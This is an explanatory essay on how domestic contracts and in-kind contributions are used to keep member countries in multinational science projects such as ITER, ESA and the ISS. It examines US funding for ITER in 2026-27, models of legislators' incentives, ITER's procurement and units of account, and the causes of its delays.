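# Using contracts and in-kind contributions to keep countries in multinational science projects

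## Why would contracts at home keep a country in an international project?

Some scientific machines cost more than any one government will pay, so several governments build them together. The work takes decades, during which ministers change and costs rise, and no court can force a sovereign state to keep paying. One remedy is to spend the project's money with firms, laboratories and regions in every member country, so that people there lose something if their country leaves. The firms, workers, scientists and regions that gain from the project form a domestic constituency, which will press its government to stay in the project.

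A member's money can reach its own firms in two ways. With an in-kind contribution, the member provides finished parts or services instead of cash. For example, it might hire one of its firms to make a magnet, then ship the magnet to the building site. Alternatively, the member pays cash and the project places orders with the member's firms. Those orders are called the country's industrial return.

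Three projects have relied heavily on such arrangements. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. The members pay for most of it in kind, so its large components come from factories in Asia, Europe and North America. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs space programmes for more than twenty European states, which pay it mostly in cash. It spends the money under a rule called geographical return, by which each member's firms should win contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays. The International Space Station is a laboratory in orbit that the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states have kept crewed since 2000. The partners built their own modules or equipment, and they settle part of the shared running costs by trading services such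 as cargo flights.

A joint AI lab is an organisation in which several governments together fund and run advanced AI development or research. Its founders would also have to keep members that are free to leave.

### The United States and ITER in 2026

Congress authorised American participation in ITER in 2005. The Congressional Research Service (2025) estimates that the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion between 2007 and 2023, in research, design and manufacturing for 12 of the reactor's systems. That was about 9% of the total international cost. In July 2024 the ITER organisation announced that the reactor would not be fully operational until 2039 and would cost another $5.2 billion.

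Congress has since cut American funding for ITER, from $240 million in fiscal year 2024 to $200 million in 2025 and $171 million in 2026. For 2027 the Trump administration requested $77.5 million, a cut of 55%. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the White House called ITER "overbudget" and proposed moving the savings to domestic fusion technologies. According to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the department would keep designing and building hardware for ITER "with no cash contribution" while it reassessed the project's place in American fusion strategy. It had announced the same reassessment a year earlier, in its *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*.

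This is a proposal for underfunding, which means staying a member while paying less than the country promised. Withdrawal means formally leaving the project. Underfunding is harder for partners to notice because withdrawal is a single public act, while a government can underfund a little every year through a budget line that few people read. It may harm the partners just as much, since nobody can finish a reactor while one member's parts are missing. Contracts at home might work well against withdrawal and badly against underfunding, so evidence about one isn't enough to judge the other.

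The administration proposed to stop the cash, which goes to France, and to keep some of the manufacturing, which happens in the United States. This is consistent with local contracts protecting spending, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Engineers in other countries are waiting for the American parts, and the department values ITER work because it helps build an American supply chain for fusion.

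The House Appropriations Committee then rejected the cut and recommended a slight increase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Local interests may have played a part, since Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the subcommittee responsible, represents the part of Tennessee around Oak Ridge, where a national laboratory manages the American share of ITER. But the committee may simply dislike cuts that presidents propose, as it also reversed most of a deep cut to biological and environmental research and refused to end a programme that insulates poor people's homes. The committee's 34 to 25 vote is weak evidence of support for ITER because it covered the whole bill, which is described in the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (2026). Senate appropriators published their own drafts in November, and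 Congress faces a funding deadline of 11 December, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

### Concentrated gains, thin costs

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups lobby while others, with as much at stake in total, don't. Lobbying takes time and money, and everyone in the group enjoys the result whether or not they helped. In a large group where each person has little at stake, nearly everybody waits for somebody else to act. In a small group where each member stands to gain a lot, a single firm may find it worthwhile to pay for the whole campaign. Public spending often benefits a few firms a lot while each taxpayer contributes very little. A manufacturer about to lose a $50 million order therefore has far more reason to lobby than a taxpayer who would save fifteen cents if the order were canceled.

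Olson's argument is about who organises, and it leaves open why a legislator should listen to them. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) addressed that question in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*. An economist judging a public project subtracts all its costs from its benefits, wherever the money is spent. A welder's wages are a cost, because the welder could have been making something else. But a legislator elected by one district counts a local welder's wages wholly or partly as a benefit, because local voters receive them as income, and counts only the district's share of the taxes as a cost.

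In simplified form, let b stand for the project's useful benefits to the district, s for the money that the project spends there, C for its total cost and n for the number of districts sharing that cost equally. The legislator's balance is then

b + s − C/n

whereas the economist takes the benefits to the whole country and subtracts all of C. Local spending has moved from the cost side to the benefit side, and the remaining cost has shrunk to one part in n. Both changes push the same way. Legislators will want projects bigger than they should be, and some will defend a project with no useful benefits at all.

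### An example with 435 districts

Suppose a project costs the United States $870 million a year and the 435 districts of the House of Representatives pay equally. Each pays $2 million, or about $2.60 per resident in an average district. If the project spreads its contracts evenly over 218 districts, the smallest possible majority, each of those receives about $4 million a year. That pays for twenty jobs if each job costs $200,000 a year.

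A $4 million contract is not a $4 million gain. The firm buys its steel in another state, and some of its welders would have found other work. Call g the share of the contract's value that is real gain to the district. The district comes out ahead when g times $4 million is more than $2 million, which means that g must be slightly over one half. More generally, if k districts out of n share the contracts, a district with a contract gains when g is greater than k/n. The width of the spread therefore sets the bar:

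| Districts with contracts | Contract value in each | Share that must be local gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8.7 million | 23% |
| 218 | $4.0 million | 50% |
| 383 | $2.3 million | 88% |
| 435 | $2.0 million | 100% |

Each district added to the list adds one possible supporter but reduces the gain for all the others. If g were 30%, at most 130 districts could gain on balance, far short of a majority.

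Under strict accounting, then, contracts alone would seldom leave most districts better off. The argument still works in practice because few people count this strictly. A legislator who calculates the way Weingast and colleagues described counts the full $4 million as a benefit and sees a surplus of $2 million. Voters are unlikely to correct this mistake, because the cost is $2.60 per person within a tax bill, while the twenty people employed may well know which customer pays for their jobs.

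A bare majority can be enough because the House decides by majority. If 218 members want the project, the other 217 districts go on paying $434 million a year between them and get no contracts. (The Senate, the committees and the president all have their own say, so in practice 218 members of the House are a minimum.)

Sponsors often aim higher than that, and Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, offered a reason. In his model, each district has a project that is worth b to it and costs c, with b larger than c, and all districts share the cost of whatever passes. If a bare majority will fund only its own members' projects, and no legislator knows in advance who will be in it, each has a 50.1% chance of being included and an expected gain of 0.501 × (b − c). If the House instead funds every project, each district gains b − c for certain, about twice as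 much, so legislators would rather agree beforehand to include everyone. This result depends on b being larger than c. If the projects are worth less than they cost, funding one in every district leaves every district poorer, and legislators will agree only if they again treat the contract itself as the benefit.

In an international project, some of the money also leaves the country. Let h be the share of a country's payment that comes back as contracts. A district then gains only when g × h is greater than k/n. If a fifth of the $870 million went abroad as cash, contracts spread over 218 districts would have to yield 63% of their value in local gain, up from 50%. Paying in kind or having a strict guarantee of industrial return brings h close to 1, which is the basic case for both from a member country's point of view.

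### Political engineering

In these models the spread of contracts is mostly a by-product of bargaining among legislators. Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, thought that officials and contractors arranged it on purpose. *Defense Power Games* (Spinney 1990) describes two techniques that he considered halves of one strategy. "Front loading" means providing seed money for a new weapon while playing down its later cost. "Political engineering" means spreading dollars, jobs and profits over as many important congressional districts as possible, so that Congress finds it hard to cancel the weapon once the true cost becomes clear.

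His best example is the $60 billion B-2 bomber programme. In July 1989, when some members of Congress were trying to cancel it, the manufacturer, Northrop, released figures that the government had kept secret. They showed tens of thousands of jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in profits at risk in 46 states and 383 congressional districts, or 88% of the House. By the arithmetic above, contracts spread evenly over so many districts would leave hardly any of them with a net gain. Northrop's list appealed instead to the fear of a loss that voters could see and blame on somebody.

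Spinney also warned that political engineers have a reason to prefer complicated weapons, because these have more subsystems and so more subcontracts to hand out. The temptation also exists outside defence. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) used six cases, including the space shuttle and a nuclear breeder reactor, to examine the political incentives to continue, end or redirect federal technology programmes.

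Spinney's essay also contains a counter-example, which may be its most useful part for international projects. In December 1982 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, announced that it was "too late" to stop the build-up to a 600-ship navy because he and his colleagues had front-loaded the budget. Congress was less constrained than he thought. The Pentagon had planned for yearly appropriations to reach $401 billion by 1987, but Congress stopped at $286 billion. Over five years, appropriations fell $305 billion short of the plan. Yet in the same period the government cancelled only one major weapons programme, an air defence gun, and it did so because the gun performed badly.

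Spinney presented this as waste, but it can also be read as a case of programmes that were safe from cancellation and exposed to underfunding. Congress kept nearly everything alive but paid for less of it, and the Pentagon stretched production over more years, which made each weapon more expensive. It is hard to say how much the subcontracts contributed. Spinney was a critic arguing a case, and he did not compare widely spread programmes with concentrated ones. The record would have looked much the same if the Pentagon had simply hated to give up its own projects.

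### From weapons to treaties

Unlike a bomber, which needs the support of only one legislature, an international project also depends on promises between governments, and there is usually no outside authority to enforce them. Dai (2005) argued in *Why Comply?* that enforcement can come from inside the country. International agreements help some domestic groups and hurt others, and a government that wants to stay in office has to weigh their interests. In Dai's game-theoretic model, a group's influence depends on its electoral leverage, meaning its power to help or hurt the government at the polls, and its information, meaning how well it can tell whether the government is complying.

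Contracts plausibly supply both. The information matters especially for underfunding, which is easy to hide. A factory with an order for reactor parts soon finds out if the ministry stops paying. Few people at home would notice a missed cash transfer to an office in France, and nobody would lose a job over it. If Dai is right, a government short of money can be expected to cut its cash payments first and its home-built hardware last, as the American administration proposed to do in 2026.

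Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, modelled voters who disagree about an agreement because some gain from it and others lose, and concluded that democratic institutions help compliance only under certain conditions. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, studied compliance with world trade rules and traced differences among democracies to their electoral institutions. Most of the theory in this field is based on the American Congress, whose members each represent one place and have unusual power over the budget. A factory closure in one town may have much less political effect where voters choose between national party lists or where the cabinet controls spending.

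### Four links

The claim that contracts keep a country in a project depends on four linked claims, all of which must be true.

1. Contracts reach many places. The project has to spend widely enough that many legislators have something to lose, without cutting each contract so thin that nobody cares about it.
2. Recipients notice and organise. A firm that sells valves to thirty customers may not know that one of them is building a fusion reactor, or may not mind losing the order.
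3. Legislators respond. They vote, write letters or bargain for the project when they would otherwise have left it alone. A member who always liked fusion research is no evidence for the theory, which is why researchers have gone to voting records to separate the two.
4. Their response changes the decision. The country stays, or pays more, than it would have done without them.

There is less evidence for the later links than for the earlier ones. Anyone with a project's accounts can map its contracts, and supporters of expensive projects like to publish such maps. Northrop's list of 383 districts was evidence for the first link only. The House committee's stand on ITER in 2026 shows legislators defending the project, but their reason is unclear and the outcome is still open. Testing the fourth link requires knowing what a government would have done if the contracts had gone elsewhere, which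 usually no one can observe.

### When contracts give a reason to leave

A government that sells a project to voters as a source of contracts gives them a reason to check whether the contracts arrive. Suppose a country pays $100 million a year and its firms win $60 million of work. Its finance ministry can say that the country is subsidising foreign competitors, and the firms that lost the bids will agree. If nobody had promised a return, the same $60 million might have seemed like a bonus. ESA tracks each member's return coefficient to watch for such shortfalls.

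Stephen Chaudoin makes the wider point in a working paper highlighted by the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013). Scholars who expect institutions to mobilise supporters of compliance should also look at the people who stand to lose from it, since they have reasons to organise too.

ITER took about 30% of the US federal fusion science budget between 2020 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, money that other laboratories and companies could have used. In its request for 2027, the Department of Energy proposed cutting ITER's funding by $93 million while adding $35 million for partnerships with private fusion companies and $33 million for research on the fusion fuel cycle. The companies and laboratories in line for that money are also a domestic constituency, but for a programme without ITER. A government that wants to leave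 can therefore offer its legislators other contracts, with all of the money spent at home, which is a better offer than the tax saving considered in the 435-district sum.

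## How does ITER share out its construction work, and what does that cost?

ITER's seven members signed the treaty that created it in November 2006. Europe, which hosts the reactor, took on about 45.5% of the construction, and the other six took on about 9.1% each. According to the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*, members provide 90% of this in kind and the rest in cash. (Workshop slides titled *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015) put the in-kind part at 84%.)

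To turn a share such as 9.1% into parts of a reactor, the negotiators put a value on each component and divided the components so that the values of each member's components added up to its share. The ITER Organization, the project's central body, oversees the design and puts the machine together, but it doesn't buy most of the parts.

### One piece of the vacuum vessel

The vacuum vessel is the doughnut-shaped steel chamber that will surround the hot fuel. It consists of nine sectors, each about 12 metres tall and weighing roughly 400 tonnes.

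Work on a sector begins with a procurement arrangement, an agreement between the ITER Organization and one member's domestic agency. It sets out the technical requirements, the management rules and the value the member will be credited with. *ITER Project* (Farineau, 2011) lists the 55 arrangements members had signed by June 2011. South Korea signed for its part of the vessel in November 2008, and Europe signed for seven sectors exactly a year later.

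The ITER Organization and the domestic agencies divide design work differently depending on the part. For some parts, the ITER Organization states only what the part must do, and the domestic agency designs it. For others, the ITER Organization draws up a concept and the agency works out the details. For "build-to-print" parts, the ITER Organization supplies a detailed design and the agency has the part made.

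Europe's domestic agency, Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, invites bids and signs contracts with firms. Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto worked with it on the last European vacuum vessel sector (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Hyundai Heavy Industries built Korean sectors in Ulsan. Fusion for Energy pays its firms in money. When the work passes an agreed milestone, the ITER Organization checks the documents and releases credit to the agency.

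Firms usually ship the finished part straight to the ITER site. If it comes from outside Europe, Fusion for Energy pays to move it to the site from the port of Fos-sur-Mer or Marignane airport. Europe's last sector had arrived by October 2026, almost 17 years after Europe signed the arrangement. By then Europe was responsible for five sectors instead of seven, and Korea for four instead of two.

At the site, workers join each sector to two large magnets and a thermal shield, as described in the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council*. Cranes then lower this "sector module", which weighs about 1,100 tonnes, into the pit where the reactor will stand. Workers installed the seventh of the nine modules on 25 and 26 November 2026, with less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two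 are due in the first half of 2027.

### An artificial currency

The credit is measured in ITER Units of Account. According to the ITER Organization's financial report for 2023, one unit equals $1,000 in January 1989 money, and the Director-General converts it into euros each year using a European consumer price index. In 2014 a unit was worth about €1,700. The European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019) forecast that Europe's work on the vacuum vessel would earn a total of 89,560 units, or about €152 million at the 2014 rate.

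Using real currencies would have caused problems because exchange rates and wages change a great deal over twenty years, and the same part costs more to make in some countries than in others. If members received credit for whatever they spent, a member with an inefficient factory would get more credit for the same part. With a fixed value, the member owes a working part, and its partners don't need to know how much it spent.

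Because the value is fixed, a member also pays for any cost overruns on the parts it makes. According to Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), a member has to earn the full value of an arrangement "independently of the actual cost". If the cost doubles, the member pays double and gets no extra credit. In a 2005 law, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the US Congress allowed the country to join only if it would not have to pay for overruns on components made in other member countries.

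Suppose members A and B each owe a magnet with a credited value of 50,000 units. A builds its magnet for €70 million. B pays higher wages and has trouble with its welds, so it spends €160 million.

| | Member A | Member B | Both magnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in units | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Credit at the 2014 rate | €85 million | €85 million | €170 million |
| Actual spending | €70 million | €160 million | €230 million |
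| Cost of both at this member's prices | €140 million | €320 million | |

Under the treaty, A's and B's contributions count as equal, even though B spent more than twice as much. If repairs to B's magnet then cost another €40 million, B pays all of it.

According to the 2015 workshop slides, the real cost of a contribution may be several times its credited value. Members have also had to renegotiate when one took over another's work. Japan took over some of Europe's procurement in return for annual cash payments, then asked for another €75 million, which Europe agreed to in 2014 and has nearly finished paying.

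Late design changes are an exception. If the ITER Organization alters a part after a factory has started making it, the factory charges more, and it would be hard to blame the member. Since 2015, a central Reserve Fund has covered these costs. Fusion for Energy still says such changes were "a major problem" in previous years.

The unit of account puts no price on delay. While the project waits for a missing part, all members go on paying for the central staff and the site. In 2023 they paid the ITER Organization €541 million in cash. As an upper bound, suppose that one late part held up the whole project for a year and cost that much again. If the member responsible had a 9.09% share, it would pay €49 million and the others would pay €492 million. The true figure would be lower, since much of the cash buys work that the project needs anyway. A member therefore has a strong reason to make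 its part cheaply but a much weaker one to make it on time. A government that delivers late because it underfunds its domestic agency passes most of the cost of waiting to its partners.

### Why ITER has no single price

The ITER Organization can't calculate the full cost of construction because it doesn't manage what members spend on their parts, and members don't report it. It can add up the credits for those parts and the cash, but the credits are values agreed long ago, and the cash leaves out most of the machine.

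Estimates of the total cost usually scale up from Europe, which does publish its costs. The ITER Organization once scaled up a European estimate of €6.6 billion for construction to about €13 billion for all seven members, "if all the manufacturing was done in Europe". The bottom row of the table above is an extrapolation of this kind, so it is uncertain.

By the end of 2025, Fusion for Energy's estimate for ITER construction had reached €23.3 billion in 2025 prices. Dividing by Europe's share of 45.46% would give about €51 billion for the whole reactor. The Congressional Research Service reaches a total of about $20 billion by adding increases of $5.2 billion announced in 2016 and another $5.2 billion announced in 2024 to an initial projection of $10 billion. These two reasonable methods differ by more than a factor of two. The larger figure is based on European prices everywhere and includes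 Fusion for Energy's own running costs until 2034, so it probably overestimates what governments will spend. The smaller figure depends on announcements by an organisation that doesn't have access to most of the bills.

Europe's own figures are more useful for tracking cost growth. Science|Business' *Auditors say EU's nuclear fusion project still causing concern* reported that Europe's contribution to construction had risen from €6.6 billion to €12 billion, and Fusion for Energy now puts it at €16 billion. The three estimates may not cover exactly the same items, but the increase is far too large to be explained by accounting differences. Inflation can't explain it either, because all three are in 2008 prices.

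### Why several members make the same part

The negotiators considered what each country would learn about fusion as well as the value of its work. If they had given all the magnets to one country, the vessel to another and the concrete to a third, each could have contributed its share, but the country that poured the concrete would have learned little.

Members joined partly to prepare their industries for the next step, a demonstration power plant. The ITER Organization's *Manufacturing for ITER* describes this as an important purpose of the sharing scheme, and adds that the division followed each member's interests and industrial abilities. An American law of 2005 required the country's share of high-technology components to be at least proportionate to its financial contribution. When several members want advanced components, they have to divide the same few among themselves. Every member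 except India was given part of the magnet work.

Farineau's list and the ITER Organization's account together show how finely they divided them:

| Component | Who makes what |
|---|---|
| Toroidal field coils, the D-shaped magnets around the vessel | Superconducting cable: China, Europe, Japan, Korea, Russia, United States. Winding: Europe, Japan. Steel structures: Japan |
| Central solenoid, the magnet in the middle | Cable: mainly Japan. Magnet: United States |
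| Poloidal field coils, the horizontal ring magnets | Cable: China, Europe, Russia. Coils: Europe five, Russia one |
| Vacuum vessel | Sectors: Europe five, Korea four. Ports: Korea, Russia. Shielding inside the walls: India |
| Divertor, the exhaust system at the bottom | Inner targets: Europe. Outer targets: Japan. Dome: Russia |

The cable for the toroidal field coils is the most extreme case. Manufacturers need a special production line to enclose it in a metal jacket. By June 2011, China, Japan and Russia had each set up such a line, Europe and the United States were starting theirs, and Korea was negotiating with Japan. The project was heading for at least five lines to make one product. Each line needed its own tooling and tests before production could start, and a single supplier would have paid for these only once or twice.

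Having more makers also raises the chance that one of them will be late. If six makers each have a 90% chance of finishing on time, independently of one another, the chance that all six do is only 53%. Just two makers, Korea and Europe, were building the vacuum vessel's sectors, but the ring can't close until both finish. Korea's second sector left the factory in June 2021, while the ITER Organization was still waiting for Europe's first in July 2024.

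Duplication also has a benefit, because a second maker can take over from the first. Production of two sectors moved from Europe to Korea, which would have been much harder if Korea hadn't already been making sectors.

### Who can give orders

The ITER Organization mostly can't hire contractors or withhold payment for bad work, as the owner of an ordinary building site can, because the factories work for the domestic agencies. It can refuse to release credit, but it can't hire a different firm. Ina Backbier, a senior coordinator at the ITER Organization, described the organization and the agencies as partners "without a typical client/supplier relationship".

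This matters most at interfaces, where one part has to fit another. A toroidal field coil could contain Russian cable, wound in Europe and enclosed in a steel structure from Japan. It has to fit against a thermal shield from Korea and a vessel sector from Korea or Europe. If the designers move a support by a few centimetres, several agencies may have to amend contracts in different countries, and each will want to know who is paying for the change.

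Quality control has a similar problem. The vacuum vessel is ITER's first nuclear safety barrier, and the French regulator deals only with the ITER Organization, which therefore has to answer for welds made overseas by a firm it did not hire.

The ITER Agreement requires an independent review of management every two years. In the 2013 review, the American firm Madia & Associates called the leadership weak and said that the central staff, who would assemble the machine, should see their own success as dependent on the domestic agencies' success. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*, the firm added that this "has not been the case to date". Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research, reported that the ITER Council, in which the members' governments sit, approved reforms in response to all of the recommendations. A new Director-General took over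 in 2015. He introduced the Reserve Fund and stricter controls on design changes, and he and the heads of the domestic agencies began meeting on a new board.

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Department of Energy's August 2013 estimate for the American share of ITER. It found that the department had mostly followed good practice in preparing the estimate. But the estimate couldn't serve as a firm plan, in part because it depended on an unreliable international schedule. Uncertainty in that schedule can leave a member's domestic agency not knowing when its parts will be needed, even if it manages its own factories well.

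### How much of the delay came from sharing?

The 2010 plan scheduled ITER's first plasma, or hot ionised gas, for November 2019, and the 2016 plan moved it to 2025. Under the current plan, Baseline 2024, ITER skips this early test and aims to start substantial research in 2034 with a more complete machine. Operation with the full fusion fuel moves from 2035 to 2039. According to the European Court of Auditors, the project would now end in 2059 instead of 2042.

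ITER's agreed cost is still unclear. In June 2024 the ITER Council let the project use the new baseline as a working plan without formally approving it. Fusion for Energy's 2025 accounts still treat the new cost proposal as unapproved, although a footnote cites an updated overall project cost that the Council approved in June 2025. For Europe, the auditors reported that the estimated cost of everything Fusion for Energy has to deliver rose from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion, both in 2024 prices, mainly because of the new baseline. By the end of 2025 the estimate was €27.6 billion in 2025 prices.

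Some causes of the slippage have little to do with sharing. The pandemic would also have delayed a project run by one country, as would the problems with the French nuclear regulator, at least in part. The ITER Organization also decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium, which is toxic and wears away faster. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the change at about $1 billion, roughly a fifth of the increase announced in 2024. The 2016 schedule also contained no spare time. Independent reviewers had confirmed 2025 as the earliest feasible date on the assumption that nothing would go wrong.

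It is harder to tell whether delays from unfinished designs are a cost of sharing the work. The European Commission reported that some in-kind deliveries were up to 45 months behind the 2010 schedule, and it listed unfinished and changing designs among the main causes. It blamed the complexity of a machine that nobody had built before, which any builder would have faced. But sharing probably made each design change slower and more expensive, because the change had to pass through procurement arrangements and national contracts that members had already signed.

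The same goes for defects. The ITER Organization had to repair several key components, and in 2023 its workers were removing the old cooling pipes from thermal shield panels to fit new ones. Korea had taken on the thermal shield under a single arrangement, so the fault did not come from several countries making mismatched pieces. A buyer with direct control over the factory might have caught it earlier, but ITER's published reasons for the new baseline don't show whether that is so.

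Of ITER's delays, the late vacuum vessel is the one most likely to have been caused by sharing the work. Alain Becoulet of the ITER Organization listed late deliveries, such as the vessel's, as the first reason for the new baseline, ahead of quality, the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Installing the sector modules also sets the pace for the rest of the schedule. Even so, a vessel built by a single country might have been late too, particularly if the slower of the two countries that shared the work had built all of it.

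Some evidence also suggests that dividing parts among members was not the main cause of delay. *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* reported that in the year to August 2013 the project met 92% of its milestones for the most critical components, including the vessel and the main magnets, but only 52% of those for all components. The vessel and magnets were among the most finely divided parts of the machine, so if division were the main cause of delay, they should have met a smaller share of their milestones than other components. However, managers presumably watched these components more closely than the rest, and the milestones may not have been equally demanding.

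ITER has done better recently while still sharing out the work. In November 2025 the ITER Organization (2025) reported that for two years the project had been somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than planned. The sixth sector module was installed almost six months early, according to the ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026). The members are still contributing in kind, so better management and more settled designs seem to matter a lot. But the plan already included years of delay, and most of the progress has been in assembly, where the central body is in charge and many of the members' parts have already arrived.

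It seems likely that sharing the work raised ITER's costs by duplicating production lines and slowed every correction, and that the machine's novelty and poor planning caused many of the problems that needed correcting. This reading is harder to defend because there is no ITER built by a single country to compare with. Nobody has credibly estimated how many of the years of delay came from each cause.

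### What members get for the extra cost

Defenders of the system see ITER as a training programme as well as a machine, and don't claim that it is the cheapest way to build a reactor. *Achieving Industry Buy In*, a 2017 presentation by Leonardo Biagioni, then head of contracts at Fusion for Energy, lists the agency's aims. The first is to deliver Europe's parts on budget and on time, and the second is to broaden Europe's industrial base for a future fusion market. On this view, the money spent on five cable lines went partly towards building five industries that can make superconducting cable.

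How much a member learns depends on which parts it makes. Six members made cable for the toroidal field coils, but only Europe and Japan wound it into coils. A country that wanted to build its own reactor would have to learn the missing steps elsewhere. The training is also worth much less if no power plants follow, or if private companies succeed with designs that need different parts.

The other defence of sharing out the work is political, since a finance ministry may refuse to send €100 million to France but agree to spend €130 million in its own factories. If so, sharing is worth the 30% premium to the project, because the reactor would not be built if it depended on cash.

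Europe has recently shown a preference for contributing hardware over cash, even though it hosts ITER and its firms are best placed to win the project's cash contracts. The tungsten wall means that ITER needs more heating power, including 48 additional gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with microwaves. Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, offered to deliver up to 16 of them if it could pay correspondingly less in cash. According to the European Court of Auditors, the aim was to strengthen the EU's industry in a critical fusion technology. The proposal came from an agency rather than a vote in a parliament, and a body whose job is to place contracts might be expected to want more of them.

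## Has the construction work kept ITER's members in?

The United States has wavered more than any other member, so it is the best place to look for an effect of the construction contracts. It left ITER in 1998, returned in 2003, and in fiscal year 2008 Congress refused almost all the money for the American contribution. American factories had few ITER orders to lose in those years. Hundreds of firms have won orders since, and Congress has not repeated that refusal. However, the 2006 treaty and the money already spent also made leaving harder, so the contracts may be only part of the reason the country has stayed.

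### The 800 companies

More than 800 companies in 46 states have contributed to the American share of the reactor, according to *Industry Impact* (2026) by US ITER, the project office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Northrop's map for the B-2 covered the same number of states. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) puts total awards to companies, universities and national laboratories at more than $1.5 billion. The Department of Energy puts awards to companies alone at over $1.4 billion through 2024.

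The $1.4 billion averages $1.75 million for each of the 800 companies, or a little under $100,000 a year over the 18 years from 2007 to 2024. At the $200,000 per job assumed in the 435-district example, that pays for about half a job at each company, which few firms would lobby Congress to protect.

Some orders were much larger than the average. General Atomics in San Diego made the modules of the central solenoid magnet, and it surely has more at stake than a firm that supplied some valves. But US ITER's list of key contracts and awards has only 33 entries, in 18 states. It includes no company from the other 28 states on the map.

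The list also leaves out the value and date of each contract. A firm that shipped its last part ten years ago counts as much as one that is halfway through a large order, although only the second would lose anything if Congress stopped paying. Judging how many legislators have a reason to defend ITER would require knowing how much each district's firms are still owed.

Not all of the money reaches firms, either. By the end of fiscal year 2024, Congress had appropriated $2.9 billion for the project, including $554 million in cash for the ITER Organization, so at most 81% stayed in the country. Companies had won contracts worth about half of the total. Much of the rest pays for work at national laboratories, mainly Oak Ridge and its partners in New Jersey and South Carolina. Under the earlier formula, a district gains on balance only when g × h is greater than k/n. If firms get back half of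 what the country pays, h is 0.5. Contracts spread evenly over half the districts would then leave none of them better off, even if every dollar were pure gain. This does not apply to the laboratories' districts, which each get a large amount.

### Congress paid for hardware and stopped the cash

For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration requested $77.5 million for ITER, the same amount that it later requested for 2027. Congress provided $170.7 million, more than twice as much. That was still 15% less than in 2025, but the Department of Energy's breakdown shows that the cut fell entirely on cash:

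| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER hardware | 144 | 171 | 78 |
| ITER cash contribution | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| All other fusion research and facilities | 590 | 635 | 678 |
| Total | 790 | 806 | 755 |

Money for hardware rose by 19% while the cash contribution disappeared. Something similar had happened ten years earlier, when Congress withheld the cash starting with fiscal year 2016 but kept paying for equipment, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Dai's theory would predict this pattern, and seeing it twice, under different presidents, makes coincidence less likely.

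Another explanation fits just as well, at least for 2016. Cash pays for the central organisation in France, and members of Congress were unhappy with how it was run. They may have withheld the cash to punish bad management, and perhaps would have done so even if no American firm had held a contract. The two motives are hard to separate because the cash went to an organisation that Congress distrusted and also paid for no jobs in the United States.

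Either way, the hardware money isn't enough to cover what the United States owes. The department expects the whole US contribution to cost $6.5 billion and to be complete in late 2039. If Congress accepted the 2027 request, it would still need to provide another $3.1 billion afterwards, including $703 million in cash. That is about $262 million a year for twelve years, or $149 million a year if the project doesn't use its $1.36 billion reserve for unexpected costs. At $77.5 million a year, paying the remainder would take about 40 years, or 23 if the reserve isn't used. The United States could therefore remain a member in good legal standing while delivering its parts long after its partners needed them.

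### Was the House defending ITER or last year's budget?

According to the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the House committee's bill provides $800 million for fusion in 2027. The Congressional Research Service reported that the committee had recommended slightly more for ITER than in 2026. That leaves at most about $629 million for all other fusion work, about $48 million less than the administration wanted. When it had to choose, the committee seems to have put ITER ahead of extra research at home.

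This evidence looks weaker when compared with the rest of the bill. The charter covers seven research programmes in the department's Office of Science, from supercomputing to nuclear physics. The White House wanted to cut all seven, by between 1% and 54%. The House bill brought each to within about 6% of its 2026 level. One can therefore predict the committee's decisions quite well from last year's budget, without knowing where ITER's contractors are. Fusion as a whole ended up 0.7% below its 2026 level, which is unremarkable among the seven.

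Last year's budget may already reflect years of lobbying. But if ITER's contractors had unusual influence, ITER would probably do better than programmes whose money goes mostly to laboratories and universities, and there is little sign that it does.

The public arguments for the money were mainly about national goals and research, not factories. Chuck Fleischmann, whose subcommittee wrote the bill, presented the bill as a way to promote energy dominance, prosperity and national security, aims broad enough to cover everything in it. The department's scientific advisers ranked ITER as a top priority in 2024. In the document proposing the cut, the department argued that a 9.09% contribution gives American researchers and industry access to all of the project's science and engineering. It also mentioned the 46 states, but as evidence that ITER had strengthened American industry.

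Neither the House bill nor the draft that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November is law yet, so the 2026 appropriation is still the latest completed test.

### Contractors that have finished their work

One possible reason for weak support is that contractors lose their stake when they deliver. US ITER reports that the American share is more than 54% complete and that every component of the central solenoid has reached France. Once a magnet has shipped, its maker has been paid for most of the work and has less reason to care what happens to the reactor. If so, in-kind contributions protect a project best in the middle of construction and less towards the end, when partners have spent the most and a withdrawal would do the most harm.

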